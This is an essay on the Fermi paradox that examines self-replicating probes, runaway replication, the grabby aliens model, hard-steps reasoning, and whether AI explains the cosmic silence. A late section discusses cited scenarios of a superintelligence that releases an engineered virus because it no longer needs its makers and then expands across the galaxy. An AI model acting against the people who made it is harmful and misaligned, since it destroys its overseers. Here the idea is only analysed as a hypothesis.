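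Cancer is also a misleading guide to the consequences. A tumour almost always dies with its patient, but a runaway probe could leave for another star, and one surviving lineage might be enough to overrun the galaxy. Evolution has also tested the body's immune system over hundreds of millions of years by eliminating animals whose defences failed, while the builders of the first probe would have no such record to rely on.

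Even a tiny risk adds up if there are many builders. Roughly four in ten people in rich countries develop cancer, so Wiley's ratio implies about four runaways per million explorations. At Newman and Sagan's rate of one new civilization every ten years, a billion would have appeared over ten billion years. If a tenth of them explored the galaxy with probes this safe, there would have been about 400 runaways. One prudent civilization might accept the risk, but in the crowded galaxy Sagan imagined, some probes would have run out of control long ago.

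Ellery argues that evolution would have little time to act, because probes that each make two copies could outnumber the galaxy's stars after 24 generations. But this ignores distance. To cross 100,000 light years in 24 generations, each generation would have to travel more than 4,000 light years. With Tipler's flights of 5 light years, the crossing would take 20,000 generations.

The same distances matter for a safeguard that Ellery has since developed. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes it as a cap on the machines' replication cycles, modelled on the way most human cells stop dividing after a certain number of generations. If the cap applied to a whole line of descent, 24 generations of 5-light-year flights would end 120 light years from home. Such probes would be much safer, but we could infer nothing from their absence here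 about civilizations farther away.

### One exception is enough

Even if self-copying probes are too dangerous to build, the danger explains why none is here only if every civilization that could have launched one recognized the danger and acted on it. Hart raised this objection to explanations based on alien behaviour, and the writer David Brin called it the "Principle of non-Exclusiveness", according to Centauri Dreams.

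If there are a billion civilizations, as in Newman and Sagan's paper, the chance that none ever launches is at least even only if each one's probability of launching is below about one in a billion. The low end of Wiley's estimate allows a larger share to launch. He multiplies the number of societies, counting each colony separately, by the share that send probes, the number of missions each attempts, and the fraction of the galaxy each mission reaches. Assuming that at least a tenth of societies send probes, he gets between 100 and 100 billion probes in our solar system now. Even the lowest figure falls below one only if fewer than one society in a thousand sends probes.

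These calculations treat each civilization's decision as independent, which is unfair to Sagan and Newman. The danger of runaway copying would be much the same for everyone, so it is more plausible as a universal motive for restraint than a taste for contemplation is. Even facing the same danger, though, some civilizations would trust their safeguards, and others might think it safer to launch first. The decision might also rest with a small group rather than a whole species.

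Abstention might not have to be universal to stop expansion. In a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, which Wiley describes, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of founding others, and expansion eventually stops because colonies that stay put surround the ones that would go on. Wiley found that this result depends on colonies never dying or changing policy. When he gave each colony a 1% chance per time step of switching policy, settlement eventually filled the whole simulation. A ring of colonies that stay put also would not obstruct a probe that can stop at an empty system.

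### Policing the exceptions

Civilizations that refuse to build probes might still destroy those built by others. Suppose that probes begin replicating out of control 1,000 light years from the nearest civilization willing to stop them. The news takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs another 10,000 years to get there. Tipler's slow probes take 17,000 years to fly to the next star, so the ship might reach them when they have badly overrun one planetary system but not yet arrived at a second.

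By then, fast probes would have spread about 275 light years in every direction and reached around 350,000 stars. A force that could deal with an outbreak this large would probably need to copy itself too. The alternative is to keep guards near every star, but then there should be guards here. So even if policing explains why there are no probes, we still have to explain why there are no police.

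The guards could be hiding. Newman and Sagan had speculated that an ancient civilization might impose a "Codex Galactica" that forbade others to colonize or contact inhabited planets, and noted that we could test the idea by detecting civilizations elsewhere. But such a codex would not support the claim that prudent civilizations refuse to build these machines, since its enforcers would need a network about as extensive as the one Tipler proposed.

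### Machines that prey on machines

An explanation that did not rely on anyone's choices would avoid the problem of exceptions. In another letter to *Physics Today* in 1982, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested that the probes would attack each other. A probe is a richer and more convenient source of parts than an asteroid, so sooner or later some machines would stop recognizing their own kind and start cannibalizing them. In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand similarly argued that mutant predators would hold back the spread of the original probes.

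The standard description of predators and prey is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. If x is the number of predators and y the number of prey,

dx/dt = −ax + bxy

dy/dt = cy − dxy

Without prey, the predators die out at rate a, and without predators, the prey multiply at rate c. The terms in xy describe their encounters. The two populations rise and fall around the equilibrium y = a/b, x = c/d. Since a/b is greater than zero, the predators limit the prey without eliminating them.

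In 2019 Duncan Forgan added movement through the galaxy's habitable zone to a predator-prey model of probes. According to Ellery, the populations oscillated before settling with large numbers of prey spread across the zone. The idea in Universe Today's headline, *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other*, is therefore a poor answer to the Fermi paradox. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) concluded that mutants would reduce the total number of probes even less than earlier research had suggested.

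Wiley objects that a predator that arises to the east of the home world can't catch probes already heading west at the same speed. It can only leave a "shadow", a region beyond it that the original probes never reach. Enough predators on all sides could confine one civilization's probes, but the probes of several civilizations would tend to fill in each other's gaps. We might live in such a shadow by luck. Even then, we would have to explain why the predators, which are also self-copying machines, had not come here either.

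### Errors that accumulate

The other possibility is that the machines would wear out. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) argues that we have almost no evidence of how machines age beyond the roughly 50 years of the Voyager mission. On a voyage of tens of thousands of years, radiation makes metals brittle, tin whiskers grow, and the repair equipment itself deteriorates. This is a serious problem for Tipler's slow probes, but a fast probe that flies for a century needs to last only about twice as long as the Voyagers have.

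In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) asks what happens if each generation of machines is slightly worse than the one before. The idea comes from research on ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, including the proteins in new ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate levels off. Below a critical accuracy, each generation makes a worse one until the process collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. The same could happen to a probe even if its software stayed perfect, because its worn tools would make poorer tools for the next probe.

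Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which the quality of the nth generation is

S(n) = qⁿ

With q = 0.95, each copy works 5% less well than its parent. Copying takes 500 years at first, slows down as quality falls, and stops when quality drops below 10%. The probes fly at 1% of the speed of light between stars 5 light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000 years, and the probes never get beyond 225 light years.

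The model assumes that q is always below 1, which guarantees a breakdown. Kowald acknowledges that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, as living cells do, but argues that nobody would want to. Even without ageing, accidents and disease would kill individuals within a few thousand years, so they would have little interest in distant stars. They would choose a probe that copied itself quickly over one that lasted indefinitely, and would accept less accurate parts to save time.

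This explanation, too, has to hold for every civilization. One that planned further ahead or had better quality control would be an exception. Under the model's formula, reducing the loss per generation from 5% to about 0.01% would allow the 20,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy.

Kowald also gives every probe in a generation the same quality, whereas real copies would vary. Ashworth (2022) argued in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* that failure is not inevitable, because the mutants that happened to work best would leave the most descendants and keep spreading even as other copies broke down. But this selection favours whatever copies itself most successfully, whether or not it still follows its makers' instructions. If Ashworth is right, probes are more likely to reach us, but also more likely to become the runaway machines that Sagan and Newman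 feared.

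## Grabby aliens and expansion driven by AI

Hart and Tipler asked why nobody had reached us, while Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, asked why we have appeared so early in the life of the universe. They answer that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They call a civilization grabby, or loud, if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the space it holds, and prevents new civilizations from arising there. Quiet civilizations do not expand in this way, so they are hard to see.

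### Hard steps and our early date

The puzzle rests on an idea that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Suppose that life must pass through n steps in order, such as the first cell and the first animal, before it can produce a civilization. Each step has a small, constant chance of happening in any given year, and step i would take aᵢ years on average. It is a hard step if aᵢ is much longer than T, the time for which the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time is roughly

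P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Almost every planet fails, but the chance of success grows as the nth power of T, the time the planet stays habitable. With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Biologists have used the same model since 1953 for cancer, which develops when a cell collects several unlikely mutations, and the model fits the ages at which people get cancer.

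The model can also be used to estimate n. On the rare planets that complete every hard step, each step takes about T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it is, and about the same time is left at the end. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four hard steps. Life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues settle on six and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

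About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If their planets stay habitable for a similar time, nearly all civilizations should arise around small, dim stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets stay habitable. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1% of civilizations appear as early as we did. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we are among the first 11% when n = 6.

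The puzzle would be easy to explain if small stars were bad for life, either because their flares strip away atmospheres or because one side of each planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like ours, and that planets covered in ocean would escape most of these problems. The size of the puzzle depends heavily on whether they are right, which nobody knows.

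They explain our apparent earliness with a deadline. If grabby civilizations take all the available space within the next few billion years, no new civilizations will arise around dim stars after that, so those stars' long future is irrelevant. We should compare our date only with those of other civilizations that arise before the deadline, and by that standard we are not especially early.

### Three parameters and three observations

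In the model, the chance that a grabby civilization has started in a given galaxy-sized region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another has already taken the region. Each civilization then expands at the same speed, s, until it meets a neighbour. Three observations fix the three parameters:

- The power, n, comes from the timing of events in the Earth's history.
- The time constant, k, comes from today's date. Hanson and colleagues assume that we have some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, and that our place and time are typical of where grabby civilizations begin. Today is then roughly a random draw from their starting dates.
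- The speed, s, comes from the fact that we see no alien territory in the sky.

Today's date is evidence about when grabby civilizations appear, whether or not we become one. Hanson and colleagues compare this to judging a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, which is informative even if you never jump.

The inference about speed relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where the conditions for them hold. We could have arisen only in space that nobody had taken. If a civilization starts at a distance d, its light reaches us after d/c years and its frontier after d/s years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the warning we get is

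d/s − d/c

An observer a billion light years from where a civilization began expanding could see it a billion years before it arrived if it expanded at half the speed of light, 110 million years before at 0.9c, and 10 million years before at 0.99c. Slow expanders would therefore be visible for a long time, typically as patches in the sky much larger than the full Moon. Fast expanders would already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen.

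According to the published summary, grabby civilizations expand at over half the speed of light, but the paper's simulations suggest a higher speed. With an expansion speed s of half light speed and n = 6, at least three quarters of new grabby civilizations can already see another one when they start. They are more likely to see none only if s is above about three quarters of light speed.

### What the model implies about our neighbours

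Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, although their light has not reached us. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

In a press release, Grabby Aliens (2021), the team estimated that there is about one grabby civilization per million galaxies and announced that "Aliens are real". The model does not support so much confidence. It uses three observations to set three parameters, which leaves none to test it with, and it assumes that grabby civilizations exist. The argument for their existence is that they would explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history, so it is only as strong as the case that our early appearance needs explaining.

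The model also limits how many quiet civilizations we can expect nearby. Suppose there are R quiet civilizations for every grabby one, so that each has a 1/R chance of becoming grabby. With n = 6, R must exceed about 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. R must exceed 10 million before we should expect one to be active now, even if quiet civilizations last a million years. These figures assume expansion at nearly light speed. At half that speed, the required values of R are four to eight times smaller.

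Anyone who thinks that humanity has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading across the universe should expect to find nobody else in the galaxy. If the galaxy is full of quiet civilizations, something almost always stops them from expanding, and it would probably stop us too. Hanson and colleagues mention that this argument is weaker under the rule that gives more weight to universes with more observers, which Kipping also considered, because that rule favours larger values of R.

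### Tipler's inference from an empty sky

Our solar system is a biased test for grabby civilizations, though Tipler treated it as a fair test of whether anyone had launched probes. Everyone who evolves on their own planet will find that nobody else has taken it, whether grabby civilizations hold 1% of the universe or 99%. Kipping's simpler model, which drops the hard steps, has the same limitation.

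Tipler's conclusion about our own galaxy largely holds. A frontier moving at half the speed of light crosses the Milky Way in about 200,000 years, so a grabby civilization that began in our galaxy would almost certainly have taken the Earth before we evolved, unless it began very recently. If there is only one grabby civilization per million galaxies, we should not expect another in ours anyway. But we cannot extend the conclusion to the rest of the universe, where there could be many grabby civilizations that we cannot see.

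The selection effect also applies only to visitors that would have prevented us from existing. A probe that copied itself in the asteroid belt and left the Earth alone would not have prevented us from existing, so the absence of such probes, if we could establish it, would still be evidence of the kind Tipler wanted.

### Were the steps really hard?

The argument is much weaker if evolution had no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These are considered improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

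Mills and colleagues give other reasons why an event might appear to have happened only once. Earlier or rival versions may have died out without leaving recognizable fossils. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic machinery about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of this second origin. The first success may also have prevented later ones by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Life may have prevented itself from starting again in this way, since the oxygen it released destroyed the chemical conditions in which it began.

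They attribute our late arrival in Earth's history to how long the environment took to become fit for us. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago.

Delays alone are compatible with the 2021 model, because Hanson and colleagues allowed for steps that take a fixed time. Such steps shorten the period available for hard steps without changing the power law. But if there are no hard steps, a planet's chance of producing a civilization stops growing once its environment is ready. Long-lived planets then lose most of their advantage, and humanity's early appearance is much less surprising. Civilizations would also be more common, which makes it harder to explain why we see none unless very few expand.

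Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they accept that the rise of oxygen might have been unlikely. Telescope observations may help settle the question, because if oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare even on planets that have life.

### Why are we not grabby aliens?

Hanson and colleagues reason that if most observers live around red dwarfs, the most common and longest-lived kind of star, it is suspicious that we do not. In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) applies the same reasoning to their model. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should belong to them, and it should be just as suspicious that we do not, so Barta concludes that the model replaces one improbable coincidence with another.

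The natural reply is that Hanson and colleagues compare civilizations at the time they arise, so later inhabitants of grabby territory are not in the sample. Barta objects that this choice is arbitrary, because if we can exclude grabby observers on the grounds that we know we are not grabby, we can also exclude observers around red dwarfs on the grounds that we know our star is yellow, which would remove the puzzle.

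The choice is less arbitrary than that, because a young civilization around a red dwarf would see an empty sky and ask the same question we do, whereas a citizen of a grabby empire would not. Barta's reasoning also counts against any populous future, including one in which our own descendants settle the galaxy, because we would then be improbably early humans. Many people would sooner doubt the method than accept that. But the grabby aliens model relies on a similar method to show that we are early, so its defenders have to explain why the method works in one case and fails in the other.

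Barta also considers whether the expanders might be automated probes with nobody aboard, or unconscious artificial intelligences, and so not observers. Most observers would then live on the planets where they evolved, as we do. Barta finds this explanation unappealing because a civilization that expands without limit seems likely to populate at least some of its territory.

### Expanders that stay hidden

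An expanding civilization might also avoid visible engineering and let new life evolve in its territory, stepping in only when someone threatened to become a rival. It might want to hide from stronger neighbours or study newcomers. More people like us would arise in this kind of territory than in grabby territory, so if we reason as though we were random observers, we should take seriously the possibility that we live in one of these quiet territories.

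A hidden civilization would need restraint from every faction for a very long time, although a large majority might be able to hold a few defectors in check. It would also remove the deadline by which new civilizations must appear, so the deadline could no longer explain why we are so early, unless the hidden civilization begins to suppress new life later, perhaps after meeting a competitor. The bigger weakness is that we would see an empty sky whether or not the watchers existed.

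Hanson and colleagues exclude hidden watchers by definition, but they consider grabby territory that looks only slightly different from the rest of space. In that case, we could infer nothing about the speed of expansion from our failure to notice the territory, and the speed could be much lower. Astronomers might then find the borders as long, faint circular arcs across the sky.

### The energy needed to reach other galaxies

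The 2021 model contains nothing specific to AI. Its civilizations could be biological or mechanical, and Hanson and colleagues assume expansion on the grounds that competing species and organizations tend to spread into new territory. Claims that AI makes expansion more or less likely come from other writers.

Machines are the obvious candidates for the journeys the model requires, since flights between galaxies at half the speed of light would take millions of years. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that a civilization capable of interstellar travel could also colonize other galaxies, as Ivliev (2026) recounts in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

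The energy required is easy to estimate. A probe of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At half the speed of light, a 10-kilogram probe has about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy. Sending one to each of 30 million galaxies, the most that Hanson and colleagues expect one civilization to hold, would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in a hundredth of a second. Ten kilograms is very little for a self-copying factory. If each probe instead carried Freitas's 443-tonne seed, and had a thousand times that mass at launch to allow for braking, the total would rise to just under six days of the Sun's output.

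A civilization confined to one planet could not collect enough energy for this, because the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. For a civilization that could collect most of its star's output, building a machine that still works after millions of years in space looks much harder than supplying the energy.

### Could AI explain the silence?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests that AI may stop civilizations before they spread beyond their home planet. He borrows Hanson's idea of a Great Filter, a barrier somewhere on the path from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space. AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilization will probably develop superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy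 it. Garrett therefore estimates that civilizations last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation becomes N ≈ 0.01L, where L is this lifetime in years, which leaves one or two civilizations in the galaxy at any time.

That could explain why we hear no radio signals but not why we see no probes, because an AI that destroyed its makers might go on to build them. Garrett acknowledges that a civilization of machines would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He treats the lack of any sign of one as further evidence that something stops civilizations early.

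But only one of Garrett's two scenarios could stop the machines as well. A nuclear war started by AI-controlled weapons may destroy the AI along with the industry that maintains it, but a superintelligence that releases an engineered virus because it no longer needs its makers would survive. Garrett's figures imply one new civilization every hundred years, or about 100 million over ten billion years. For AI to explain why we see no aliens, none of these civilizations can have produced a machine that both outlived its makers and expanded. Such a machine would itself be a grabby civilization in the 2021 model.

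Garrett was not the first to consider AI spreading through the galaxy. In most of the simulations in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), which were based on the Drake equation, artificial intelligence came to dominate the Milky Way. As a speculative solution to the Fermi paradox, the paper suggests that the machines would ignore us because they would regard us as neither a threat nor a resource. This explains why they might not make contact, but not why we see no trace of them, since machines with no interest in us could still mine the asteroids for metal.

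### Would a rational AI expand?

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that AI might keep civilizations at home without destroying them. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilizations to let AI make the decisions that become too complex for human judgement. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational adviser would recommend against it.

Ivliev agrees about prestige but argues that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilization that wants to survive, or to preserve its knowledge, has good reason to keep copies elsewhere. He expresses the condition for sending them as

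pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on its own survival, and c is the cost of the programme, measured on the same scale as V. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 0.01c needs only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, so c is tiny and almost any concern for survival is enough.

The condition leaves out the danger that Sagan and Newman feared. If the probes themselves have a chance q of destroying the civilization over the same period, it becomes

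pV > c + qV

When c is negligible, this reduces to whether p is greater than q. A cautious AI might then refuse to send self-copying probes, however few resources they required. Ivliev answers that it would limit replication, with each probe making only two or three successors and the home civilization able to shut any of them down. Shutting down distant probes would involve the same long delays as policing them, but a civilization could avoid most of the risk by sending backups that cannot copy themselves. Another difficulty with Popov's explanation is that every AI would have to reach the same conclusion, whatever its makers had asked it to value.

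Ivliev expects the machines to be small, economical and hard to detect, and concludes that no old civilization near enough to reach us ever became capable of building them. He also thinks we can infer less about expansion from our failure to see an expanding frontier than Hanson and colleagues suppose. A survey using the infrared satellite WISE found no galaxy in which a civilization had obviously turned most of the starlight into waste heat, but it could not have detected machines like these.

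In the 2021 model, we are early because grabby civilizations set a deadline for new civilizations to arise. If AI expands as quietly as Ivliev expects, it would set no such deadline and could not explain why we are early, because probes that use few resources and avoid living planets would leave room for new civilizations.
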